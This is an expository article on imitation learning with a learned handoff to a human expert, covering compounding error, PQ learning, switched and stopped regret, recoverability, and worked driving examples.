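# Handing control back to a human expert in autonomous systems: switched policies and the regret of the handoff

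## Imitating an expert, and why the learner needs a way to stop

A learned controller can steer a car or choose a drug dose well for a long time and still meet conditions its training did not prepare it for. One response is to let it act alone until such conditions arise, then pass control to an expert, usually a person, for the rest of the task. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) call this combination a switched policy and study how a controller can learn from recorded data when to hand over control, with a mathematical guarantee on the result. Their work combines the older subjects of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill by copying demonstrations, and selective classification, in which a predictor may decline to answer.

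### States, actions, costs and policies

Many times a second, the computer in a self-driving car crossing a town receives a state, s, which describes the car's position and speed, the bend ahead, and the surface of the road. The computer responds with an action, a, such as a steering angle or a pressure on the brake. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the computer makes its next decision. One drive is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, H. The full record of an episode, (s₁, a₁), …, (s_H, a_H), is its trajectory. Each step also has a cost between 0 and 1, which is low when the car drives smoothly in its lane and high when it is in a ditch.

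A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, so a car at a given bend and speed always steers, say, five degrees left. A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, so the car may steer five degrees left one time and six the next, even in the same state.

A finite-horizon Markov decision process combines these pieces into a tuple M = (S, A, P, c, H). S and A are the sets of states and actions, c is the cost function, and P is the dynamics, which give the probability of each starting state and, for every state and action, the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

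If a policy π drives in M many times, the average of its total cost approaches the expected cost

J_M(π) = E[c₁(s₁, a₁) + … + c_H(s_H, a_H)].

The regret of π is J_M(π) − J_M(π*), where π* is the expert's policy. This is the extra cost of letting the learner drive instead of the expert. It can be negative, because Goel and colleagues do not assume that the expert drives perfectly.

A stopping time, τ, is the step at which the learner stops and gives up control. The choice to stop at step h may depend only on what the learner has observed up to and including the state s_h, before it picks an action there. "Stop at the first snow" is therefore a stopping time, but "stop ten steps before the skid" is not, because following that rule requires seeing the future. If the learner finishes the drive alone, τ equals H+1.

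### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Good drivers cannot write down the rule they steer by, but an engineer can record how they drive. Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to turn the recording into a policy, a function that predicts the expert's action from the state. As Bagnell recounts in *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), Dean Pomerleau used this method to make a vehicle steer itself at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s. He collected pairs of coarse camera images and steering angles while driving, then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image.

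When a car steers wrongly, it changes the next image it receives, whereas in most supervised learning, such as reading handwritten digits, an error doesn't affect the next input. Bagnell describes how driving errors compound. After one small error, the car leaves the centre of the lane and its camera shows a view that was rare in the training data. Another error is then more likely, and it takes the car nearer the edge, where training examples are rarer still. Often the car ends up off the road. In a racing video game, a driver that had learned by cloning failed three to four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this. Neither underfitting nor overfitting explained the failures, because a linear predictor was adequate for the driver's steering and errors on held-out data stayed close to errors on the training data.

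Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on this effect, which goes by the name of compounding error. Suppose the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε on average over the states that the expert visits. One would hope for about Hε mistakes in an episode. What Ross and Bagnell could guarantee is much weaker:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε.

With a deterministic expert, the learner stays in states that the expert's own driving produces until its first mistake, so the error rate ε applies and the chance of any mistake during the drive is at most Hε. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere the demonstrations never covered, where it can incur the full cost of 1 at each of up to H remaining steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most H²ε. For a drive of 1,000 decisions and one error in 10,000, Hε is 0.1 and H²ε is 100. *A Reduction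 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), has the learner drive while the expert supplies the correct action for every state the learner reaches. The learner then trains again with these corrections added to the training data. Bagnell reports that failures in the racing game fell to nearly zero with the same number of examples from the expert. The method requires an expert who can label the learner's own states, which is hard to do on roads where the car has yet to drive.

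*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports excellent results for plain cloning on existing benchmarks. It takes these results as a sign that the benchmarks are too simple to show the harder cases of compounding errors.

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024, according to Goel and colleagues, that cloning with a logarithmic loss needs a number of demonstrations that does not grow with the horizon H, provided that the total cost is bounded and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the dependence on H returns when the learner's class of policies does not contain the expert. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially in H, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025).

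### When the dynamics change

Even the favourable results hold only if the car drives where the expert drove. Goel and colleagues drop this condition. Their training environment M and test environment N have the same states, actions, costs and horizon, but the dynamics may differ by any amount. This difference is called the dynamics shift. In their example, a car that learned to drive on dry, sunny roads meets a blizzard, and a normal turn of the wheel that used to carry it round the bend now causes a crash.

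The expert's policy π* stays the same in both environments. It can still include driving differently on snow, because snow is part of the state. The assumption fails if the state omits something the expert reacts to, such as ice that the driver feels through the wheel but the camera does not show. Goel and colleagues also cover the case where different experts supply the data for M and N, with weaker guarantees.

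The learner has two sets of data, both recorded before it is let loose in N:

- expert trajectories from M, with states and actions;
- expert trajectories from N, with states only.

The paper's main example of state-only data is dashcam footage. A company can fit its own fleet with instruments that log every steering command. For a new city, it may have only public footage, which shows where competent drivers went but not how they steered. Similarly, a fully instrumented intensive-care unit records the exact doses used to treat sepsis, but those doses may be unavailable in another setting. Neither data set contains costs.

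The learner cannot work out the missing steering commands from the car's movement in the footage, because it does not know the dynamics of N, including how steering moves a car there.

### Why no fixed answer is safe on an unseen road

Now suppose the expert visits none of the same states in M and N. Even unlimited data from M then leave the expert's actions unknown in every state that matters in N. Goel and colleagues conclude that a learner that must always act cannot keep its regret low across all the experts that fit its data.

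A small example shows why the footage from N does not help. The car comes to a snowy bend, and the demonstrations from M include no snow. If the snow is firm, braking brings the car round the bend and coasting puts it in the ditch. If there is ice under the snow, the outcomes are reversed, because braking locks the wheels. The expert brakes in the first case and coasts in the second, so the dashcam shows the same pictures in both, of a car entering the bend and leaving it safely.

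So the two worlds produce identical data, however much the learner collects. If the learner brakes with probability p, it lands in the ditch with probability 1 − p on firm snow and p on ice. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2. If k steps remain and each step in the ditch costs 1, the expected cost is therefore at least k/2 in one of the two worlds. This bound holds for any learning algorithm, because the data are the same in both worlds.

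A learner that is allowed to stop avoids the dilemma, because it can see that the bend is unlike anything in its demonstrations and decline to choose. In the blizzard example of Goel and colleagues, the car "safely pulls over". But pulling over on ice also takes some driving skill, so the value of being able to stop depends entirely on what happens next. When an expert is available, the learner hands control to the expert.

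A car that stopped at every junction would be safe but useless, so Goel and colleagues impose two requirements. Completeness requires the stopping rate in M, the probability that the learner stops before the end of an episode, to be at most ε. Soundness requires the regret in N to be at most ε. The learner can stop as often as it needs to in N, and if N is strange enough, it may have to stop in every episode.

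### The single-prediction ancestor: PQ learning

This pair of requirements comes from work on classifiers that make one prediction at a time. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set of inputs on which it answers, and it abstains on all others. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Most research since then has assumed that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs.

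Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, removed that assumption. One of their examples is a program that learned to detect abnormal lung scans from images made before 2019 and then receives scans of patients with COVID-19. Their framework, PQ learning, gives the learner labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled examples from a distribution Q. P and Q may differ in any way, as long as the correct label for each particular input stays the same. With high probability, the learner must achieve

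Pr_P[abstain] + Pr_Q[answer, and answer wrongly] ≤ ε.

Errors are counted under Q but abstentions under P, because no learner can be guaranteed to abstain rarely under Q. If the inputs have nothing in common with the training data, the right response may be to reject nearly all of them. Counting abstentions under P is enough to rule out a learner that rejects everything. It also helps limit rejections under Q, because the rejection rate under Q exceeds the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

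The snowy bend shows why the learner needs to abstain. The learner also needs the unlabelled examples from Q to detect suspicious clusters of inputs. A learned classifier is usually wrong on some inputs, and an adversary who finds one can fill the test set with copies of it. The same can happen when a new disease produces many similar scans. Each scan looks normal by itself and only the cluster is suspicious, so a rule that fixes its rejections before the test data arrive will miss it.

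Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, looks for such trouble through disagreement. It first fits h to the labelled data. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test examples, and rejects all inputs on which the two differ. It repeats this search until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test examples, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

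The proof uses the fact that the correct classifier, if the class of classifiers contains it, is itself a possible rival. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test examples, counting only those it answers, the search could pick the correct classifier and would not have ended. Unnecessary rejections are rare because every rival matches h on the training data, so Rejectron never rejects a training example and therefore seldom rejects new inputs of the same kind.

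This protection requires more data. With n examples of each kind, error and rejection shrink in proportion to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of classifiers is. Ordinary supervised learning without any shift achieves d/n. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples in PQ learning, compared with about ten times as many in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this slower rate.

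Goel and colleagues extend the scheme to whole drives. Expert trajectories from M replace the labelled examples, footage from N replaces the unlabelled ones, and the rivals become validator policies, whose disagreement with the learner's policy triggers the stop. But unlike a classifier reading lung scans, whose answers don't affect the next scan, a driving policy affects the states it meets next. The footage from N contains only states that the expert's driving led to, so it is a fair sample of what the learner will meet only until the learner first departs from the expert. If the stop comes later, the expert may take over a car that is already skidding. Switched regret includes the cost of that skid, because it compares the cost of the whole drive with that of the expert driving alone.

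## The switched policy and three ways to measure its cost

A handoff splits a drive between two drivers, so judging its timing means deciding which parts of the drive to count and what to compare them with. Goel and colleagues use two measures and suggest a third in a footnote. The same handoff can look good on one measure and very bad on another.

### Who acts at each step

Before the drive begins, the learner has a base policy, π₀, which it learned from the demonstrations, and a rule that determines the stopping time τ. At each step h, events follow in this order:

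1. The state s_h arrives.
2. The learner applies its rule to everything it has observed so far: s₁, a₁, …, s_{h−1}, a_{h−1}, s_h.
3. If the rule does not call for a stop, π₀ chooses the action a_h. The drive incurs the cost c_h(s_h, a_h), and the dynamics produce the next state.
4. If the rule calls for a stop, then τ = h. The expert policy π* chooses a_h and every later action.

The switched policy follows the learner's policy π₀ on steps 1 to τ−1 and the expert's policy π* on steps τ to H. The expert takes over in state s_τ, which the learner's earlier actions helped bring about. The expert drives all H steps if τ = 1, and the learner drives all of them if τ = H+1.

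Neither the list in step 2 nor the demonstrations contain costs, so the learner cannot use the rising cost of a drive to decide when to hand over control. The list contains the whole history of the drive, so the learner may act at a bend on one drive but hand over to the expert at the same bend on another drive where the car swerved earlier.

The handoff is final, and the expert takes over instantly, with the same policy it would have used from the start. A real driver who first has to look up from a phone will do worse than π*, and the definition does not account for this.

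Ross and colleagues had already used a switched policy in the DAgger paper, but only in a proof. Their policy runs the learner for a fixed number of steps and then the expert, and they compare neighbouring switching points to bound the regret of a learner that never hands over control. DAgger can also let the expert choose the controls for a fraction of the time while it collects data, but the finished policy drives alone. Goel and colleagues turn the switched policy into one a car could use, and they let the moment of the switch depend on what happens during the drive. They credit Rayan and Tewari (2025) with a similar one-time handoff for predicting sequences in an unchanging environment.

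### Three regrets from four costs

The rule may stop at different steps on different drives, so each measure is an average over many drives in the test environment N. Four average costs are enough to write all three:

- L is the learner's cost before τ.
- T is the expert's cost from τ to the end, after it takes over from the learner.
- X₁ is the expert's cost before τ when it drives alone from the start.
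- X₂ is the expert's cost from τ to the end when it drives alone from the start.

In symbols, L = E[c₁(s₁, a₁) + … + c_{τ−1}(s_{τ−1}, a_{τ−1})] with π₀ choosing the actions, and X₁ is the same expression with π* choosing them. If τ = 1, both sums are empty and equal 0. L and T come from the same drives, so L + T is the full cost of the switched policy, J_N(π^sw). In the same way, X₁ + X₂ is the full cost of the expert alone, J_N(π*). The three regrets are then:

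switched regret = J_N(π^sw) − J_N(π*) = (L + T) − (X₁ + X₂)

stopped regret = L − X₁

asymmetric stopped regret = L − (X₁ + X₂)

An expert who drives alone never hands over control, so to compute X₁, Goel and colleagues run the learner's stopping rule on the expert's own drives and count the cost up to the step where the rule would have stopped. That step can differ from the one where the rule stops the learner. For example, a rule that stops the drive after four fast steps will stop a fast learner at step 5 but never stop an expert who always drives slowly. Stopped regret then compares four steps by the learner with an entire drive by the expert.

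No cost is negative, and this is enough to show that switched regret bounds the asymmetric stopped regret from above. Subtract one formula from the other and only T remains:

switched regret − asymmetric stopped regret = T ≥ 0.

Therefore, if switched regret is at most ε, so is the asymmetric measure. Subtracting the asymmetric measure from stopped regret leaves X₂, so stopped regret is also an upper bound on the asymmetric measure.

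Switched and stopped regret do not bound each other. Switched regret minus stopped regret is T − X₂, the extra cost the expert incurs from τ onwards because it starts from the learner's state instead of the state it would have reached itself. This difference is large when the learner hands over a car in trouble, but it can also be negative. Suppose the learner overtakes a slow lorry on its first step at a cost of 0.3, where the expert would have stayed behind at a cost of 0.1. If the expert takes over at step 2 and the clear road lowers its cost over the rest of the drive by 0.5, stopped regret is +0.2 and switched regret is −0.3.

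In an episode with a single decision, T and X₂ are always equal. Either the learner makes the decision and the episode ends, or the expert makes it in a starting state that the learner could not affect. Stopped and switched regret are therefore equal, as Goel and colleagues point out. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both reduce to the probability of a wrong answer under Q, which is the error that PQ learning controls. The choice of measure matters only when one decision affects the next.

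### A ten-step drive

A hypothetical ten-step drive shows how much the measures can differ. The road bends sharply at step 5. The expert drives slowly and incurs a cost of 0.1 per step, for a total of 1.0. The learner drives fast and incurs no cost unless its speed causes a problem.

The expert brakes if it takes over a fast car at step 2, 3 or 4. The braking step has a cost of 0.3, and each later step has a cost of 0.1. A car that is still fast at step 5 crashes, whoever is driving, and incurs a cost of 1 at each step from 5 to 10. Goel and colleagues account for crashes the same way in their simulated lunar lander, where every step after a crash has the maximum cost.

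Suppose the learner hands over at the same step on every drive. The rule depends only on the step number, so it stops the expert's own drives at that step too. With a handoff at step 4, the learner's cost is 0 over the first three steps, and the expert's cost is 0.3 at step 4 and a total of 0.6 over the remaining six steps. The total is 0.9, which is 0.1 less than the expert's cost when driving alone. Over the first three steps, the learner's cost is 0 and the expert's alone would be 0.3, so stopped regret is −0.3.

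| Handoff step τ | Learner's cost before τ (L) | Expert's cost from τ on (T) | Total cost | Stopped regret | Asymmetric stopped regret | Switched regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +5.0 |

Stopped regret improves with every row and is best for the handoff that ends in a crash. Each additional fast step lowers the cost by 0.1 compared with the expert, and the crash happens in the part of the drive that stopped regret leaves out. The asymmetric measure is −1.0 in every row, so it is the same for a learner that never drove and one that handed over control when a crash was already unavoidable.

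Switched regret depends on both the time saved and the state of the car at the handoff. Braking adds 0.2 more to the expert's cost than an ordinary step does, and each fast step saves 0.1. Switched regret is therefore +0.1 for a handoff at step 2, 0 at step 3 and −0.1 at step 4. One step later, it jumps to +5.0. The learner's cost is 0 in the last two rows, so the whole change comes from T, which rises from 0.9 to 6.0.

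If the handoff is late enough, the other measures also increase, because the learner incurs some of the crash penalty before handing over control. With a handoff at step 6, stopped regret is +0.5 and the asymmetric measure is 0. If the learner never stops, T and X₂ are both 0 and all three regrets equal +5.0.

Even switched regret can fail to reveal a crash, because it is an average. Suppose a learner hands over at step 4 on fifty drives and at step 5 on one, which crashes. The fifty good drives each save 0.1 and the crash adds 5.0, so the switched regret over all 51 drives is zero. A bound on switched regret limits how often crashes happen only to the extent that the cost function makes a crash's cost large relative to the savings on ordinary drives.

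### Tasks that can end and tasks that go on

Stopped regret fits a system that can end its task safely, because little that matters happens after τ. For example, it fits a trading program that stops while it holds no shares, but not one that stops with a large open position, which somebody still has to sell.

Engineers call a safe ending for a vehicle a minimal risk condition. BSI, the British standards body, defines this in its entry *Minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. The condition that qualifies depends on the vehicle and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, may halt where it is.

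Under SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, a Level 4 system is expected to reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver, but a Level 3 system may not be able to. According to Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, which reproduces the SAE wording, some Level 3 systems can pull over only when there is a clear shoulder beside the lane. Otherwise the system has to request that the user take over, and the car is still moving when the user does. The drive continues after τ, so switched regret is the right measure.

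Whether a particular stop is safe enough to justify stopped regret is a harder question. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares three Level 4 cars that all stop in a live traffic lane:

- One has a broken driveshaft.
- One faces a road that a blizzard has made impassable.
- One has lost its sensors in a collision with a deer and can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear.

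No software could have brought either of the first two cars to the shoulder, so the essay accepts the live lane as their minimal risk condition. The car that hit the deer could still have driven there, and only its automated system was at fault, so the essay counts its stop as a failure. The essay argues that if any state a system reached counted as minimal risk, every system that can stop would qualify as Level 4. Stopped regret has the same weakness, because it assigns no cost to what follows a stop, wherever the car has stopped.

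San Francisco saw such costs on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. If τ is the moment a car gave up control, all of this happened after τ, so stopped regret would leave it out.

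One could fix stopped regret by adding a penalty that depends on where the system stops, small for a wide shoulder and large for an intersection. Switched regret already includes such a penalty, T, which is the average of the expert's cost-to-go from s_τ, the expected cost from that state to the end of the episode with the expert in control. This suits tasks that continue whatever the controller does. A patient with sepsis still needs treatment when a dosing system stops, and the doctor who takes over has to deal with the effects of the doses already given.

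The asymmetric measure is harder to match to a task. Goel and colleagues describe it as comparing the learner's cost before the handoff with the expert's cost for the entire route. A positive value is strong evidence against the learner, because its cost for part of the route is already higher than the expert's would have been for all of it. A negative value is weak evidence either way, as the table shows.

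Goel and colleagues introduce the asymmetric measure because of a puzzle in their results for stochastic policies. Their bound on switched regret can shrink faster with more data than their bound on stopped regret, even though switched regret covers the whole drive. This happens when the expert's random choices between actions make little difference to the eventual cost. The asymmetric measure never exceeds switched regret, so the faster rate applies to it too, but it achieves this by making the comparison more lenient. The slower rate for stopped regret remains unexplained, and they list it as an open problem.

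### Completeness and soundness

The first row of the table shows a gap that all three measures share. If the learner always hands over at step 1, the switched policy is the expert's policy, so switched regret is zero in every environment and for every cost function. Stopped regret is also zero, and the asymmetric measure takes its lowest possible value.

Soundness alone therefore cannot rule out such a learner, and completeness has to do so. In the switched version of the problem, the two conditions are:

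completeness: α_M(π₀, τ) = Pr(τ ≤ H) ≤ ε, with π₀ driving in the training environment M

soundness: J_N(π^sw) − J_N(π*) ≤ ε, in the test environment N

The stopped version keeps the same completeness condition but replaces switched regret with stopped regret. The stopping rate α_M is measured on the learner's own drives, so if the learner leaves the expert's usual states in M and then stops, that stop counts against its allowance.

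Both conditions use the symbol ε, but for quantities with different units. The stopping rate is a probability, whereas regret is a cost and can be as large as C_max, the upper bound on the total cost of an episode. The two limits need not be equal. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) sets a separate limit on errors on test data in its version of PQ learning.

In the ten-step drive, let N be a snowy road, and let M be the same road when dry, where a fast car takes the bend safely. A rule that always hands over at step 4 has a switched regret of −0.1 in N, but its stopping rate in M is 1. Now suppose the learner tosses a weighted coin before each drive, and drives the whole way with probability p and otherwise hands over at step 1. Its switched regret in N is 5p and its stopping rate in M is 1 − p. With ε = 0.1, soundness requires p to be at most 0.02 and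 completeness requires it to be at least 0.9, so no value of p satisfies both.

The learner has to react to something that differs between the two roads. The rule "hand over at step 4 if there is snow" never stops on the dry road and has a switched regret of −0.1 on the snowy one, so it meets both conditions. This works only if the snow is visible by step 4. If it first becomes visible at step 5, any rule that waits for snow hands over a car that is about to crash. The learner would then have to hand over earlier on both roads or drive more slowly from the start.

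Completeness leaves the stopping rate in N free, but Goel and colleagues give a bound on it for deterministic policies in case N is not too different from M. The stopping rate in N is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the probability that the rule stops the expert's own drives in M;
- the total variation distance between the states that the expert passes through in M and in N;
- the probability, on the expert's drives in N, that the rule has still not called for a stop when π₀ first disagrees with the expert.

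If these are 1%, 20% and 2%, the learner stops on at most 23% of its drives in N. The last quantity, which has no counterpart for single predictions, appears because a learner that misses the right moment to stop can steer the car into unfamiliar states and trigger the rule there. If the expert's drives in M and N have no states in common, the bound is uninformative.

Neither condition counts the expert's time. In the table, handoffs at steps 1 and 3 both have a switched regret of zero, although the expert drives ten steps in the first case and eight in the second. The stopping rate treats a handoff at step 2 the same as one at step 10. In Chow's older model of abstention, by contrast, each refusal to answer adds a fixed penalty to the loss from errors, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) explains. In practice, there may be too few experts to answer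 every request. Waymo's cars can ask for confirmation before they cross a junction with dark signals, and the company told Smart Cities Dive (2025) that these requests exceeded its capacity to answer them during the San Francisco blackout.

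## Unrecoverable states: why the last moments before the handoff decide its cost

In the ten-step drive, the learner's fast step at step 4 adds no immediate cost but leads to a crash after the expert takes over. Judging a handoff rule therefore requires a way to attribute costs that arise under the expert's control to the learner's actions that caused them.

### The price of one more action

Let V_h(s) be the expert's cost-to-go from state s at step h in the test environment N. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected cost if the car takes action a in that state and the expert drives from the next step on:

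Q_h(s, a) = c_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})],

where V_{H+1} = 0, because no cost remains after the last step. The difference Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s) is the price of giving the learner one more action instead of handing over now.

These amounts add up to the switched regret. We can show this with a running forecast of the drive's total cost, which is the cost incurred so far plus V_h(s_h), the expected cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately.

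1. At step 1, the forecast is V₁(s₁). Its average over many drives is J_N(π*), the cost of the expert alone.
2. At each step before τ, the learner's action changes the forecast by Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h) on average.
3. From τ on, the expert acts. The forecast already assumed this, so on average it stays the same.
4. After step H, the forecast equals the actual cost of the drive. Its average is J_N(π^sw).

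Subtracting the start from the end gives the identity

J_N(π^sw) − J_N(π*) = E[ Σ_{h=1}^{τ−1} ( Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h) ) ].

Line 2 of the argument holds only because τ is a stopping time. The learner decides to act at step h before seeing s_{h+1}, so the next state is still an ordinary draw from the dynamics. If a rule could look ahead and hand over only on the drives about to skid, the identity would fail, because the drives left to the learner would no longer be a fair sample.

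For two complete policies, this result is the performance difference lemma, which *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) credits to Kakade and Langford (2002). Ross and colleagues in effect prove it by comparing policies with neighbouring switching points. Two such policies differ in a single action, so the difference in their costs is due to that action, and summing these differences over all steps gives the learner's total regret. With a handoff, the sum stops at τ − 1.

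The ten-step drive has these prices:

| Step h | Expert's cost-to-go if it takes over now (V) | Cost after one more fast step (Q) | Price of the step | Sum of prices so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6.0 | +5.1 | +5.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | +5.0 |

Each sum in the last column is the switched regret of a handoff at the following step, and the values match those found earlier by adding up whole drives. Almost all the regret falls on step 4, the last step at which the expert could still have braked. The crash lasts from step 5 to step 10, but its regret is counted at step 4 because that step made it unavoidable.

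From step 5 on, handing over control makes no difference, because the car is in an unrecoverable state where the expert would do no better than the learner. A rule that reacts to signs of a crash in progress therefore acts after the only decision that could have changed the outcome.

The prices at steps 2 and 3 are negative because this expert is not optimal. It brakes as soon as it takes over a fast car, although waiting until step 4 would have a lower cost. If the expert's policy had the lowest possible expected cost in N, no action could have a negative price, and a later handoff could never lower the regret.

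On real roads, the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states is seldom this sharp. Suppose a car that is still fast at step 5 crashes only with probability q, and otherwise the expert brakes and finishes at a cost of 0.8. The expected cost-to-go at step 5 is then 0.8 + 5.2q, and the fast step before it adds 5.2q − 0.1 to the expected total cost. That step reduces the total only if q is below about 2%. When the dynamics are uncertain, "unrecoverable" is a matter of degree, and the right moment to hand over depends on small probabilities that are hard to estimate from demonstrations in which nobody crashed.

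### A constant for how forgiving the task is

The learner cannot compute these prices, because it knows neither the costs nor the dynamics of N. Imitation-learning theory replaces them with a single bound, the recoverability constant:

μ = the largest value of Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s) over all states, actions and steps.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the same quantity in terms of rewards and traces it to the DAgger paper and to 2021 work by Rajaraman and colleagues. The quantity, μ, lies between 0 and C_max, and a small value means that the expert can repair any single wrong action with little loss. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) describes the opposite case as a "car crash" from which even the expert could not recover for the rest of the episode.

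Ross and colleagues, who call the constant u, use it to improve on the quadratic guarantee for cloning. If the learner errs with probability ε on average over the states it reaches itself, its regret is at most μHε. For the earlier drive of 1,000 decisions with one error in 10,000, a μ of 2 gives a bound of 0.2, compared with 100 from the quadratic bound H²ε. Ross and colleagues expect μ to stay small when the expert, after a mistake by the learner, returns within a few steps to the kind of states it would have been in without the mistake.

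The improvement disappears when μ is as large as H. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) considers this a concern where safety matters, because one wrong action can cause failure. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm beats the quadratic growth in H, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can interact with the environment during training.

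A small μ does not help either if nobody carries out the repair. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* shows this with three small decision processes, in which the expert stays in one zero-cost state and every other state costs 1 per step. In the easiest, a single correct action leads back to the zero-cost state. A cloned policy can still accumulate a cost of order H²ε, because it has never seen the other states and may keep choosing wrongly in them. In the second, recovery takes k steps, and DAgger, which has learned from the expert how to recover, keeps the extra cost to order kHε. In the third, there is no way back, and any algorithm can incur the quadratic cost. A handoff supplies the repair that cloning lacks, provided it comes while the repair is still possible.

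The constant μ also depends on the environment. Braking late may do little harm on a dry road but be disastrous on ice, so the learner cannot infer μ in N from demonstrations in M. Even in a known environment, the learner would need to know the costs to compute μ. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* mentions that the learner could instead take the worst case over a class of possible reward functions.

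### Counting mistakes or counting drives

For deterministic policies, call an action a mistake if the expert would have chosen differently in the same state. Let K be the number of mistakes the learner makes before τ. Actions that match the expert's have a price of zero, and a mistake has a price of at most μ, so the identity gives

switched regret ≤ μ · E[K].

Another bound ignores how many mistakes there are and asks only whether there is one:

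switched regret ≤ C_max · Pr(K ≥ 1).

Up to the learner's first mistake, its drives and the expert's have the same probabilities. If the learner hands over before any mistake, the expert continues its own drive. Extra cost can therefore arise only on drives with a mistake, where it cannot exceed C_max. Goel and colleagues use this argument for stopped regret, and it also applies to switched regret because the expert's part of a mistake-free drive is unchanged too. Stochastic policies have no clear-cut mistakes, so for them Goel and colleagues instead measure the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the learner's and the expert's drives, a number that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

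To compare the two bounds, let k be the average number of mistakes on drives that contain at least one. Then E[K] = k · Pr(K ≥ 1), and the bound with μ is tighter exactly when μk is less than C_max. If the learner always hands over right after its first mistake, k is 1 and the bound with μ is never looser.

Take a drive of 1,000 decisions on which the learner errs at all in 1% of cases, with 20 mistakes on average when it does:

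- On a forgiving road where μ is 2 and every step can cost up to 1, the bound with μ gives 2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.4. The bound with C_max gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.
- If one wrong action can wreck the car at the start, μ is close to 1,000. The bound with μ rises to about 200, and the other stays at 10.
- If only a crash costs anything, and it costs 1 in total, the bound with C_max gives 0.01. The bound with μ beats it only if μ is below 0.05.

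In the ten-step drive, both bounds are loose for the learner that hands over at step 5, whose true regret is 5.0. This learner has made four mistakes, because the expert would have driven slowly or braked in each of the four states before the handoff. With μ = 5.1, the largest added cost this learner faces from a single mistake, the first bound is 20.4. The other bound is 10, with C_max set to 10, the most that ten steps can cost.

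A handoff at step 4 separates the two bounds more clearly. The learner has still made a mistake on every drive, so the bound with C_max remains at 10. But Ross and colleagues need their condition to hold only in states that the learner reaches, and this learner no longer acts in the dangerous state at step 4. The largest penalty it can incur for a mistake is therefore 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.3 for three mistakes, against a true regret of −0.1. A rule that stops the learner before the edge reduces the number of mistakes and also keeps the learner on the part of the road where each mistake does little harm.

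The bounds also need different data. Expert recordings are a fair sample of the learner's driving only up to its first mistake, so they can in principle support an estimate of Pr(K ≥ 1). Estimating E[K] requires letting the learner drive in N. Goel and colleagues have only recordings, which is a good reason to use the cruder-looking bound.

### Finding the edge when the dynamics are known

Control engineers, by contrast, usually have equations for how the vehicle moves, and can use them to work out before it drives which states are recoverable.

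In robot motion planning, an inevitable collision state is one from which every possible sequence of controls ends in a collision. The simplest case is a car approaching a stationary lorry in a single lane. At speed v, with a maximum deceleration b, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 25 metres on a dry road with b = 8 m/s², and 100 metres on snow with b = 2 m/s². A system that used the dry-road value on snow would treat a car 60 metres from the lorry as recoverable, although the car had lost the ability to stop in time 40 metres earlier. If the expert is a person, each second of reaction time adds 20 metres to the distance needed.

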